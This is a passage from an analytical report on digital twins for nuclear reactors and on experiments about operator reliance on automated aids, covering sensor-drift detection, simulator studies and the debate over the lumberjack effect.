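Most probabilistic risk assessments estimate the chance of damage to the reactor core. In *First-of-a-Kind Risk-Informed Digital Twin for Operational Decision Making*, Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues (2025) apply similar methods to an earlier stage, estimating how likely the plant is to avoid a trip while staying safe. They outline the steps but give no worked example in their summary, so the fault and numbers below are invented.

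Suppose a pump supplying water to the reactor starts to vibrate. The twin updates the pump's condition and estimates a 10% chance that it will fail in the next day. If the pump fails, a standby pump has a 90% chance of taking over in time. Continuing at full power therefore carries a 1% chance of a trip (10% × 10%).

The twin also evaluates two other options. Switching to the standby pump now has a 3% chance of disturbing the water level enough to cause a trip. Cutting power to 70% would ease the load on the running pump and reduce its chance of failure to 5%. The standby pump would also have more time to take over, so its chance of failing to do so would be only 2%. The chance of a trip would then be 5% × 2% = 0.1%.

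Next, the twin simulates how the plant would physically respond to each option. If the simulation shows that the power cut would make steam bubbles in the reactor collapse so quickly that the water level would fall below the trip limit, the twin has to reject that option, even though it had looked best.

| Option | Chance of avoiding a trip | Result of the simulation | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|
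| Cut power to 70% | 99.9% | Water level crosses the trip limit | Rejected |
| Continue at full power | 99.0% | Stays within limits | 1 |
| Switch to the standby pump | 97.0% | Stays within limits | 2 |

A decision algorithm picks the first-ranked option. The twin then sends a control signal to the equipment or informs the operator of its decision.

If the pump were in worse condition than the twin estimates, with a real failure chance of 50%, continuing at full power would avoid a trip only 95% of the time, and switching pumps would be the better choice. An operator would need to see the 10% estimate and the vibration data behind it, not just the ranking, to know this.

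Counting trips also leaves out what happens after a trip. Two options could have the same chance of a trip, but only one might leave a spare pump available. Muhlheim and colleagues require each option to keep the plant safe, but a twin that ranks the safe options by trips avoided focuses on routine events, and the severity of the trips that still occur could change.

No BWRX-300 is operating yet, so the twin has not advised a crew running one. Muhlheim and colleagues' summary mentions an operator only as someone the twin may inform, and it reports no trial with operators.

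### Reinforcement learning on a simulated plant

Lim, Pylorof and colleagues (2025), in *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors*, gave their software more authority. They studied a 280-megawatt reactor cooled by molten salt, one of the designs meant to succeed today's plants. No such reactor was available to them, so they used a detailed simulation.

The framework includes a reinforcement-learning program called the "Operator". Once a month it sets a power schedule and decides whether to shut the plant down for pump maintenance. Its goal is to meet grid demand without wearing out the pumps. A second program checks the schedule against three limits, two on coolant flow and one on temperature, and changes it if a surrogate model predicts a violation. The twin corrects the surrogate each hour with a new measurement of core power.

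In a simulated year of operation, the twin's estimate of core power stayed within 1% of the detailed simulation. That is good accuracy, but the surrogate was trained on the same simulation, and the twin received the core power every hour. The twin's errors were largest while power was changing, which is also when the pumps wore fastest.

In a separate demonstration, the requested power would have pushed a salt temperature above its limit of 890 K (617°C). The checking program detected this and reduced the request. But it relied on the same surrogate model as the forecast, and that model slightly underestimated the temperature, so the temperature in the detailed simulation still exceeded the limit.

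No human operator took part. Lim and colleagues leave human operators and a physical plant to future work.

### Outside the conditions a twin was built for

Lim and colleagues then simulated an unexpected event, a power outage in the steam generator that changed the temperature of the salt returning from it. The plant's controllers kept the core power on target, so the original twin, which measured only core power, could not detect the problem. Its surrogate had also never been trained on such an event and would have predicted the wrong response.

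The team gave the twin a second measurement, the flow through one of the pumps, and trained a new surrogate on several changes in steam-generator temperature. The new twin followed the event and changed the power schedule about half an hour after it began. The salt temperature still exceeded its limit several times, partly because the new surrogate also underestimated it. The twin also overestimated wear on the other pump, which the team attributes to noise in the estimates.

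This result is useful, but the researchers knew which event was coming and prepared the twin for it. A real crew could face an event that nobody had included in the training data. Theos and colleagues similarly found at PUR-1 that models trained on past or simulated data become unreliable when the reactor moves beyond the conditions in those data, so engineers have to keep rechecking the models and sometimes retrain them.

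A low average error can hide this problem. Suppose a twin is off by 0.5% for 8,750 hours of a year and by 20% for the other 10. Its average error is only 0.52%. If those are the 10 hours when something has broken, the average is almost useless for judging how the twin performs when the crew needs it most. Lim and colleagues make a similar point about their own surrogate. They evaluated it on average performance and don't consider it reliable for operation close to the plant's limits.

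### What happened to the operators

| Test | Plant | What the twin could do | Human operator's part | Operator performance measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUR-1 twin | Real, very low power | Forecast, recommend and move a test rod | Ran the reactor and started forecasts | No |
| Remote control of PUR-1 | Real, very low power | Move an auxiliary rod | Moved no rod by hand; no other role reported | No |
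| Oak Ridge twin | Planned power reactor | Choose an action, then carry it out or inform the operator | No trial reported | No |
| Generation IV framework | Simulated | Set power and schedule maintenance | None | No |

Tests like these can show how accurate a twin is, how fast it responds and how steadily it controls a plant. If engineers deliberately introduce faults, the tests can also show which ones the software detects. But they don't show whether an operator would still check the twin's output after a year in which it had always been right, or could still control the plant by hand.

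The tests are also too short to show much about rare failures. If a type of error occurs at random and a twin runs for a year without one, the true rate could still be as high as three a year (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate was below one in ten years would take about 30 years of operation without an error, or one year at 30 similar plants. A simulation can cover years of operation in much less time, but it includes only the faults its designers thought of.

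Purdue University is building a second PUR-1 twin in a full-scale control room, where it could run a more informative experiment. Researchers could let operators work with an accurate twin for several weeks, then introduce a small error without warning and measure how long the operators take to notice. A second group could work without the twin for comparison.

### How a wrong estimate can look right

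Slow sensor drift would be a good error to use, because it can bias a twin's estimates without triggering an alarm. Suppose a reactor is running steadily at 90% power, and a detector's reading starts to fall by 0.01 percentage points every hour. The twin updates hourly using the formula introduced earlier, with K = 0.2. It predicts no change in power, so each prediction equals its last estimate. An alarm sounds if the reading and the prediction differ by more than 0.5 percentage points.

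At first the estimate falls more slowly than the reading, so the gap between reading and prediction grows. But each update moves the estimate by a fifth of the gap. Once the gap reaches 0.05 points, the estimate moves by 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 points an hour, which matches the sensor's drift, so the gap stops growing.

| Hours of drift | Error in the sensor | Gap between reading and prediction | Error in the twin's estimate |
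|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.045 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| 500 | 5.00 | 0.05 | 4.96 |

After 500 hours, or about three weeks, the screen shows 85% power while the real power is still 90%. The gap that the alarm monitors is a tenth of the 0.5 that would set it off. The sensor would have to drift ten times as fast, by 0.1 points an hour, to trigger the alarm in that time.

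In general, the gap settles at the drift per update divided by K. A higher K gives the sensor more weight, which makes the gap smaller and the drift harder to detect. Lowering K to 0.02 would eventually raise the gap to the alarm level, but the twin would respond very slowly to real changes. Sensor drift can't be distinguished from a real change by the gap alone, because a real fall of 0.01 points an hour with a sound sensor would produce the same gap.

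The Kalman filter's margin of error wouldn't help either. A standard filter calculates this margin from the errors engineers assumed when they set it up, not from how the readings have behaved. So the twin could display a narrow, reassuring range around 85% even when the real value was well outside it.

### When the twin also controls the power

In the example so far, an attentive crew has one clue. The displayed power is slowly falling although nobody has changed anything.

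Suppose the twin also controls the reactor and is set to hold its own power estimate at 90%. Each time the estimate slips, the twin withdraws a control rod slightly to raise the power. After 500 hours, the estimate and the faulty detector's reading are both still at 90%, with a gap of only 0.05 points between them, but the real power is about 95%. By acting on its wrong estimate, the twin has raised the real power and removed the crew's best clue. The clearest remaining sign is the rod, which is further out than it should be at 90% power.

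As with the leaking vessel, a protection system with its own accurate detectors would still shut the reactor down at the correct limit, although the reactor is now running 5 percentage points closer to it. If the protection system used the drifting detector, a shutdown set for 110% wouldn't happen until the real power reached about 115%.

### Ways to catch the drift

The simplest remedy is to compare readings from several sensors before the twin combines them. With three detectors, software could raise an alarm when one differs from the average of the other two by 0.5 points. That would catch the drift after about 50 hours, when the estimate was less than half a point wrong. If the twin only averaged all three, the estimate would still be about 1.7 points wrong after 500 hours, and the gap would be even smaller than before. Comparing detectors fails if they all drift together, for instance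 because a technician calibrated them with the same faulty equipment.

In a power reactor with pumped coolant, engineers can catch that case by calculating the heat leaving the core from the coolant's flow, heat capacity and rise in temperature. If this calculation is accurate to within 1 point, it should reveal the drift after roughly 100 hours, even if every neutron detector is wrong. The extra flow measurement that Lim and colleagues added helped in a similar way, by revealing a change that core power could not. The check would be much less sensitive at PUR-1, which has no pumped coolant. In earlier experiments there, the water near the top of the pool warmed by only about 0.2°C an hour.

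Engineers can also average many gaps. Suppose random noise gives individual gaps a standard deviation of about 0.15 points. A single gap of 0.05 could then easily be chance. But if the noise is independent from hour to hour, the average of 81 gaps has a standard deviation of only 0.15 / √81, or about 0.017 points. An average of 0.05 is three times that, so it is unlikely to be chance. This test would detect the drift in about 80 to 90 hours, when the estimate was less than 1 point wrong.

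Averaging works better in this example than PUR-1's alarm would, because the gaps tend to lie on the same side of zero and the alarm discards their sign by squaring them. The alarm divides each squared gap by its expected variance. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is 3.84 plus a margin, while the drift alone would score (0.05 / 0.15)² = 0.11. Theos and colleagues also count alarms over time to distinguish brief disturbances from lasting faults. But even without the margin, the drift would raise the expected number of alarms in 500 hours only from 25 to about 31, which could easily be chance.

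A long average works only if the model is almost unbiased. A model that is always 1 point too high would set off the test even when the sensor is good. Engineers can remove such a bias by letting the twin adjust its own model, as Lim and colleagues did when their surrogate kept overestimating core power. But if the sensor is drifting, the same adjustment could build a fall of 0.01 points an hour into the model's predictions. The gap between prediction and reading would then shrink towards zero, and the crew could discover the error only with a measurement that the twin doesn't use.

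## Laboratory experiments on people using automated aids

Unlike the engineering tests, laboratory experiments have a person use the aid. The experimenter decides who gets the aid, how much of the task it does and when it fails, so a difference between groups is probably due to the aid. Most of the aids are much simpler than a digital twin, and most participants are not professional operators.

### Eighteen experiments on the lumberjack effect

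The main evidence for the lumberjack effect is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments from fields such as process control and aviation. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) reports that the meta-analysis found better routine performance and lower workload with a higher degree of automation, but worse situational awareness and worse performance when the automation failed.

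The experiments measured different things, such as the time taken to identify a fault or the accuracy of a decision, and few reported effect sizes. The researchers therefore ranked both the aids and the results. Manual work had rank 0. An aid ranked higher if it did more of the work at one stage of a task, or if it continued to a later stage, for example from analysing information to choosing an action. They then ranked the results within each experiment, counting differences that were not statistically significant as ties.

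Kendall's tau (τ) measures how well two rankings agree. Without ties, the formula is:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

An experiment with three degrees of automation has three pairs to compare. If more automation gave a better result in two pairs and a worse one in the third, τ is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. τ ranges from −1 to 1.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ | Results of single experiments as automation increased |
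|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 12 better, 3 no effect, 1 worse |
| Failure performance | 9 | −0.34 | 5 worse, 3 little or no effect, 1 better |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 worse, 4 no effect, 2 better |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 | 6 lower, 4 no effect, 2 higher |

The benefit to routine performance is well supported, but there is weaker evidence that people perform worse when the automation fails. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. This is defensible because they had a prediction, but a two-tailed test would double the p-value for failure performance from about 0.03 to 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. However, the researchers also counted every non-significant difference as a tie, which may have hidden real losses in small experiments.

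A τ of −0.34 measures how consistently performance worsened, not by how much, so it doesn't mean that performance fell by 34%. The break-even calculations earlier in this report require the factor by which severe outcomes become more likely, which can't be derived from the meta-analysis.

### Where the losses appear

Six of the experiments compared aids that stopped at analysis with aids that also helped to choose an action. The average τ in these six was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for failure performance. The researchers concluded that the losses are most likely when automation moves beyond analysis to helping choose an action. Their explanation is that choosing an action keeps people aware of the situation, and that people who no longer have to choose are less prepared when the aid stops working.

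This boundary would fall between monitoring twins and advising twins, so it matters a lot for their design. But only two of the six experiments have a result for failure performance, −0.82 and −1, and the same three researchers ran both, so I would treat the boundary as a promising hypothesis rather than an established threshold. The researchers also found no middle level below which automation brought benefits without drawbacks.

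"Failure" in these results meant a complete breakdown, after which the participant had to do the task by hand. In the leaking vessel example, the equivalent would be the twin's screen going blank. The crew would know it had lost the twin, whereas a wrong estimate of 4.9 m would stay on the screen and look normal. The researchers counted following wrong advice as a sign of poor situational awareness, so their evidence on that kind of failure is part of the weaker awareness result.

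Automation's effect on awareness also depends on how people use the attention it frees up. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving research, found that drivers who turned to other tasks were less aware than in manual driving. Drivers using adaptive cruise control still have to watch the road, but highly automated driving gives them more opportunity to look away. A twin that helps an operator watch one reactor might therefore have a different effect if the utility gives that operator three more reactors to watch.

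### An AI adviser in a simulated chemical plant

An experiment on a simulated formaldehyde plant comes closer to a digital twin that advises operators. In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) divided 48 volunteers, mostly students, into groups of 25 and 23. Both groups had alarms, plant displays and written procedures on screen, and the larger group also had an AI adviser.

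The adviser uses a model of the plant's physics and probabilities to identify a fault and forecast the next ten minutes in one-minute steps. It compares possible actions by their expected costs, counting a tank explosion as about $1 million, and recommends the best one. A reinforcement-learning program then supplies an exact setting. For example, the model might recommend a nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour, and the program might narrow this to 5.6. If the program's setting falls outside the recommended range, the participant sees only the range.

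Each participant handled three upsets. In the first, a tank's automatic pressure control failed and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, so the participant had to switch to a slow backup and reduce pump power while the backup started. The third began with a cooling fault that nobody could fix from the control room. The participant had to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating while a field operator went to the equipment.

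| Upset | Measure | Without adviser | With adviser | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control | First action | 276 s | 107 s | Yes |
| Pressure control | Corrective adjustment | 339 s | 259 s | No |
| Nitrogen supply | First action | 267 s | 63 s | Yes |
| Nitrogen supply | Corrective adjustment | 361 s | 155 s | Yes |
| Reactor cooling | First action | 190 s | 117 s | No |
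| Reactor cooling | Corrective adjustment | 788 s | 680 s | No |

The adviser clearly helped people start sooner in the first two upsets. It helped less in the third, where they had to keep adjusting the reactor's cooling. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that the complexity of that task made behaviour vary widely within each group. If real digital twins also help most with the easier upsets, conditional severity could rise without any complacency, as in the earlier example.

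The evidence on workload is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Participants with the adviser reported less frustration, but the two groups did not differ significantly in mental demand, time pressure, effort or the overall workload score. The group with the adviser also had a somewhat lower average heart rate, though this result was borderline and came from only 31 people.

The two measures of situational awareness gave different results. The groups did not differ significantly when participants rated their own awareness on a questionnaire after each upset. When the experimenters asked questions during the upset, the group with the adviser scored lower on monitoring and intervention, and slightly but not significantly lower on planning. The two methods may measure different things. If the questions during the upset are the better measure, people may not notice that they have lost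 track of the plant, and a utility that relies on operators' own ratings could miss the problem.

### Faster responses but similar outcomes

In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) analysed more data from the same simulated plant and nearly identical groups. Participants with the adviser recovered from alarms sooner, made more accurate adjustments and faced fewer alarms. They also opened fewer of the detailed plant screens. Eye-tracking showed they looked more at the adviser's suggestions than at the procedures.

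But the consequences for the plant, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups. This is the most relevant result for severity, and it doesn't strongly support either side. The adviser made people faster, but in some upsets both groups may have had enough time to recover, so that acting two or three minutes sooner made no difference to the plant.

Abbas and colleagues report in their abstract that situational awareness increased, but the group with the adviser scored lower than the other group on both measures. Within the adviser group, though, participants who followed its recommendations more closely tended to score higher when questioned during the upset. This doesn't fit the simple account that people who follow the machine understand less. Perhaps people who understood the upset could see that the advice was good. The researchers examined dozens of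 correlations, so I wouldn't rely heavily on this one.

An earlier experiment by Hsieh and colleagues (2012), described by Abbas and colleagues, tested an aid that helps nuclear operators find the right procedure for an abnormal event. The 32 participants were graduate students with backgrounds similar to those of new operators. With the aid, they made 25% fewer errors and took 25% less time, but Hsieh and colleagues did not measure situational awareness. A study designed this way could detect only the benefits of automation that the lumberjack effect predicts, not the harms.

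The chemical-plant experiments measured awareness but didn't test what happens when the adviser stays wrong. In the second upset, the adviser's model mistakes the supply failure for a faulty control valve, then corrects itself after about ten seconds. In the third, the adviser's first recommendation doesn't solve the problem, and it then recommends calling the supervisor. These imperfections are realistic, but the participant never has to overrule the adviser. The experiments therefore show faster routine responses and probably lower awareness, but not whether the lower awareness would lead to a worse failure.

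Researchers could also use here the test suggested earlier for Purdue's control room. They would let a pressure sensor drift so that the adviser recommends the wrong nitrogen flow, while another gauge still reads correctly.

### Clinicians with a biased AI

Medical researchers have deliberately given people wrong advice in experiments. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including examination results and chest X-rays, then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

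Each clinician was assigned two cases without AI, three with the AI's standard predictions, and three with an AI that the researchers had systematically biased. According to the trial registration reproduced in Veeva's *Human algorithm interactions for acute respiratory failure diagnosis*, one biased version always rated heart failure as highly likely in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, while its predictions for the other two diseases were unchanged. About half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

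| Advice | Change from the 73.0% baseline accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard AI with explanations | +4.4 points | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased AI with explanations | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Explanations appeared to recover 2.3 points of the loss, but the confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a useful benefit remains possible. Even with explanations, clinicians did much worse with the biased AI than without any AI.

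The AI estimated the likelihood of diagnoses but did not choose a treatment. In the meta-analysis's terms, it supported analysis, yet its errors still caused a substantial loss. A monitoring twin that wrongly labels a working gauge as faulty might mislead a crew in the same way, even if it never recommends an action. Whether an aid supports analysis or choice may matter more when the aid breaks down than when it gives a plausible wrong answer.

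The clinicians could still have benefited from the AI overall. If a share p of its cases had the biased predictions, the gains and losses without explanations would cancel out when:

2.9 × (1 − p) = 11.3 × p

This gives p = 2.9 / 14.2, or about 20%. If fewer than one case in five is biased, average accuracy is higher with the AI than without it. But the calculation gives every case the same weight, and a twin's errors may well be concentrated in the unusual conditions where they do the most harm.

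### Other medical experiments

Similar results appear elsewhere in medicine. In an experiment Stein describes, trainee doctors' accuracy in reading electrocardiograms fell from 57% to 48% when the researchers made the computer's interpretation wrong. Across several studies, clinicians who consulted an aid changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in 6% to 11% of cases. Experts still made these errors, though generally less often than novices.

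*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* reports a later trial that found a much larger benefit from good advice. Fifty doctors watched a video of a patient with chest pain and proposed a plan for managing the case before using GPT-4. According to Stein, access to GPT-4 raised their accuracy from 47% to 65% for one patient group and from 63% to 80% for the other. The researchers randomised whether each doctor saw a white man or a Black woman. They compared answers before and after the doctors used GPT-4, so some of the improvement could have come from simply thinking about the case again. The trial also provides little evidence of how the same doctors would have responded to deliberately wrong advice.

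Explanations may add little even when the AI's predictions help. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, then to 88.5% with added explanations, but the second increase was not significant. An explanation of why a twin expects a pump to last another month could still be useful, especially if it reveals a missing measurement, but it won't necessarily lead operators to catch the twin's mistakes.

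### Training with failures of the aid

Warning people that an automated aid can be wrong may not be enough to stop them from following it when it is. Stein describes a flight-simulator experiment in which pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, even though they had said beforehand that they would not.

According to Stein's summary of the aviation research, training that includes deliberate failures reduces automation bias more than warnings alone do, but doesn't eliminate it. In a control room, an instructor could let a crew use an accurate twin for several exercises, then introduce a wrong coolant level while leaving the side gauge correct. The crew would practise noticing the disagreement, deciding which value to believe and continuing without the twin. Ordinary accident training may not teach this, because a crew can become very good at handling a leak without ever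 receiving wrong information about it.

None of the 18 experiments in the lumberjack meta-analysis gave participants this kind of training, so their losses may be larger than those of a crew that has practised with a failing twin. The difference could shrink over time, because a crew that sees three bad estimates in training and then a thousand good ones at work might gradually return to its old habits. An experiment that ends soon after the training can't show how often a crew would need to repeat it.

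Training can also make people too suspicious. Suppose it halved both effects on the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study, reducing the biased AI's harm from 11.3 points to 5.65 and the standard AI's benefit from 2.9 points to 1.45. If 5% of cases were biased, the average benefit of using the AI would fall from 2.2 points to 1.1, even though the clinicians would be safer when it was wrong. Good training has to help people tell right advice from wrong advice, which requires independent evidence they can check.

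In experiments Stein cites, people who felt personally accountable for the result made fewer errors of both omission and commission, while following procedures alone did not provide the same protection. Teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation had failed to flag, so a second operator looking at the same twin may add less protection than a utility expects.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest using their adviser mainly when time is short and encouraging operators to work through the normal procedures otherwise. This would preserve some practice, although the experiment didn't test it. It would also mean operators relied on the adviser most when they had the least time to check it.

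Abbas and colleagues propose monitoring the operator as well as the plant. They trained a statistical model on alarms, plant data and participants' actions, and it predicted with 95.8% accuracy whether a participant would handle an upset successfully. Their system could then suggest that the operator hand over part of the work to it. That might prevent an immediate mistake, but it would also raise the degree of automation when the operator seemed least able to follow events. An earlier prompt to check a particular gauge might be safer, and an experiment could compare the two.

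### How far the results apply to a nuclear plant

Of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis, 14 used students, three used experts, and one used Air Force personnel who were new to the task. The researchers found no sign that expertise changed the lumberjack effect, but three experiments with experts are too few to rule out a difference. Licensed operators know their plant far better than a student knows a simulator after a short briefing, so they may notice an implausible estimate sooner, but they have also had more time to develop habits around equipment that usually works.

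Failures are also far more frequent in these experiments than in a plant. Participants in the chemical-plant study faced three upsets in less than an hour, in sessions of 15 to 18 minutes each. Half of the AI-assisted cases in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment had biased predictions. People who expect trouble, or who have just seen it, may check more carefully than a crew whose twin has been right for a year. Short experiments could therefore underestimate complacency, and they can't measure skills that fade over several years. But participants have less at stake than real operators, so they may accept advice more readily. Because these differences affect the results in opposite directions, nobody can correct for them by simply scaling the laboratory effect up or down.

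The surprise of a first failure is especially hard to study because each participant can experience it only once. Suppose 25 people use a digital twin and 25 work without it, and both groups then face a misleading reading. If 10 people with the twin miss the problem and 5 without it do, the miss rate is twice as high with the twin, but the difference is not statistically significant. Researchers could repeat the failure to collect more data, but it would no longer be a surprise. Larger groups are a better solution, but they are expensive when the participants are professional operators.

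Jamieson and Skraaning's more fundamental objection is that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so experiments on simple tasks can't reliably predict how people will perform in a complex plant. I think this is a good reason not to transfer the size of a laboratory effect to a control room, but a weaker reason to ignore the mechanisms. A nuclear operator can also fail to look at a gauge or believe a wrong diagnosis, even if training and colleagues make that less likely. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that the meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings. The two groups disagree about whether a later experiment with nuclear operators fairly tested the lumberjack effect.

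## Simulator studies and surveys of licensed nuclear operators

The experiment that divided the two groups took place in 2002 in Halden, Norway, where licensed crews worked in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear plant. Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology later reanalysed the data to see whether the lumberjack effect appears when professionals do realistic work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they concluded that it didn't. The crews' situational awareness improved as the degree of automation rose, and neither their workload nor their handling of a failure changed measurably.

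Wickens and colleagues, who include three of the four researchers behind the 18-study meta-analysis, replied that the experiment was not a proper test. They welcomed its realism but thought it could have missed the effect even if it was there. Part of the argument is about statistics and questionnaires, but the part that matters most for digital twins is about what it means for an automated aid to fail.

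### Eight crews and a stuck valve

Eight three-person crews each worked through four similar scenarios. They used a computerised procedure system, which displays the written procedures on a screen and, at higher settings, can carry out some of the steps itself. Each crew worked once at a manual setting and once at each of three degrees of automation, so each crew could be compared with itself across settings. The researchers randomly assigned scenarios to settings.

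A scenario began with a routine test of the plant's pressure relief system. The test took about half an hour and involved opening and closing 16 pilot valves and checking that every relief valve closed afterwards. One relief valve stuck open. The procedure system had sent its reset signal, but the plant was not in the state the next step required, so the automation could not proceed. The crew was supposed to close a block valve, a second valve that could shut off the stuck one.

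Next came a disturbance, such as a leak or the loss of a condenser cooling pump, that required the relief system to keep the plant safe. With a relief valve stuck open, the plant could cool too fast and lose coolant, so the crew had to use the block valve quickly. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, which set off the relief system and exposed the stuck valve again.

Some crews never found the block-valve solution or tried less productive ones. Those that did find it took very different amounts of time to apply it.

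| Measure | Change as automation increased | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | No significant change | |
| Task performance | No significant change | |
| Workload | No significant change | |
| Situational awareness | Better | F(3,63) = 2.68, p = 0.05 |
| Operators' rating of cooperation with the automation | Worse | F(3,63) = 14.69 |
| Operators' rating of out-of-the-loop difficulty | Worse | F(3,63) = 5.12 |

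The test results come from Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. The F statistic is the ratio of the variation between the settings to the variation expected by chance, so a value well above 1 suggests a real difference.

The awareness result is weaker than it first looks. The slides give it an effect size of 0.30, meaning that the degree of automation accounts for 30% of the relevant variation. For a test like this one, the share is:

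share = 3F / (3F + 63)

This gives 0.41 for cooperation and 0.20 for out-of-the-loop difficulty, which match the slides, but only 0.11 for awareness. The 30% seems to come from a narrower test for a straight-line rise across the four settings (p = 0.01). There may well be a steady rise, but the overall difference between the settings is borderline.

The number 63 also fits an analysis of 22 individual operators (3 × 21) rather than eight crews. Three people who have just experienced the same events will probably give related answers, and treating those answers as independent makes a result look more certain than it is. This hardly matters for the cooperation ratings, where the effect is large, but it could matter for a p-value of 0.05.

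### What the awareness questionnaire measured

After each scenario, the operators rated how important each of eight plant quantities had been, from 1 (unimportant) to 6 (very important). The researchers counted how often the operators agreed with plant experts about which quantities mattered.

Wickens and colleagues object that knowing which quantities matter is different from knowing their values. In the leaking vessel example, the whole crew could rate the coolant level "very important" while believing the twin's figure of 4.9 m. Licensed operators may also score well on the questionnaire by using general knowledge of the plant, which they have before the scenario starts. Because the questionnaire came at the end, a crew that had been confused for twenty minutes could still have scored well by catching up in the last five.

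Some of these objections have reasonable answers. The stuck valve came up repeatedly, so the operators did not have to recall one brief event. Stopping a realistic simulation to ask questions can disrupt the work that researchers want to observe. Halden researchers had earlier avoided interruptions by tracking which displays operators looked at. In two studies, those scores correlated with an established questioning method at a strength of about 0.5, but scoring the eye movements by hand took too much work. The researchers designed the questionnaire to capture some of the same information with less work. However, those correlations are evidence for the eye-tracking method and do not show how well the questionnaire agrees with it.

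The confidence intervals for the four settings overlap considerably, but this does not mean the differences are noise, because each crew worked at all four settings. Suppose three crews score 50, 60 and 70 at one setting and 54, 64 and 74 at another. The two ranges mostly overlap, yet every crew improved by 4 points. The test in the table can detect a change like this because it compares each operator's own scores across settings.

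At most, the result suggests that more automation did not stop the operators from understanding which parts of the plant mattered. That understanding belongs to the second of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, and it counts against the idea that automation leaves professionals completely lost. The result does not show whether the operators would have noticed a wrong number.

An Idaho National Laboratory report on a 2015 experiment mentions earlier research suggesting that an intermediate level of automation might be the best compromise. The Halden awareness scores don't fit that idea, since they kept rising with automation instead of peaking in the middle.

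### What the operators said about the automation

With more automation, however, the operators themselves rated their cooperation with the system lower and reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty in carrying out the procedure. These are the strongest statistical results in the experiment.

Wickens and colleagues think the study's conclusions gave these ratings too little weight, because the questions were almost directly about what the lumberjack effect predicts and the respondents were experts. They ask why anyone would collect such ratings only to discount them. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the lumberjack effect predicts performance and awareness, not how operators feel. The operators may simply have disliked an unfamiliar system, or guessed what the researchers expected to hear.

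Both readings are possible, but the ratings are also worth taking seriously because experienced operators may know that a way of working leaves little margin for error even when nothing goes wrong. If a crew tells a utility that a digital twin makes the plant harder to follow, the crew may be describing a problem that would appear only in more demanding conditions.

Self-reports have made performance look both better and worse than it was. In the chemical-plant experiment, participants with the adviser scored lower on some awareness questions but did not rate themselves lower. At Halden, the operators reported more trouble but scored higher. Surveys are therefore useful for finding out where operators struggle, but much less useful for establishing how well they would detect a digital twin's mistake.

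Crew averages can also hide differences between roles. In another Halden result from Jamieson and Skraaning's slides, the effect of a handheld device on people's understanding of the process depended on their role. A digital twin could likewise help the supervisor, who needs an overview, but not the operator at the panel.

### Whether eight crews were enough

Experiments with licensed crews are small because the crews are scarce and expensive. In *Evaluation of the Computerized Procedures Manual II (COPMA II)*, a study for the NRC, Converse (1995) tested an earlier computerised procedure system with eight teams of two licensed operators.

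With eight crews, a comparison between two settings has an 80% chance of detecting an average difference only if it is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' individual changes. If the crews' changes in response time had a standard deviation of 60 seconds, for example, the experiment would usually detect an average slowdown of 70 seconds but would miss one of 30 seconds about three times in four. Looking for a steady trend across all four settings would help somewhat.

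Wickens and colleagues argue that researchers who claim there is no effect must show that their experiment could have detected one. In their reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that power may have been low for response time and task performance, and added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. The effect of automation was still far from significant (p = 0.78 for response time and 0.70 for task performance), and they estimated the power of this larger analysis at 94%.

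This is a good answer to the question of whether automation causes a large loss. But power is always calculated for an effect of some assumed size, and small losses can matter too. In the earlier example of a plant with one hard upset a year, a rise in the chance of losing control from 9.1% to 9.9% cancelled the whole benefit of the twin. Detecting that difference would take more than 20,000 trials in each group. No simulator study will ever run that many, so the absence of a visible loss can't show that a twin's safety benefit outweighs the loss it causes.

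The scenarios also offered little surprise. A relief valve stuck in every one, so the crews may well have expected it by the second or third time. Merlo and colleagues (2000) found that people often detect the first failure of an aid poorly and later ones better. The crews' continued difficulty with the block valve shows that the task stayed hard, but not that the failure was still unexpected. The researchers randomised the order of the four settings, which is a standard precaution, but eight crews can cover at most a third of the 24 possible orders, so some imbalance could remain.

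Jamieson and Skraaning also point to experiments from other fields that found no significant loss. Three of them look less helpful up close:

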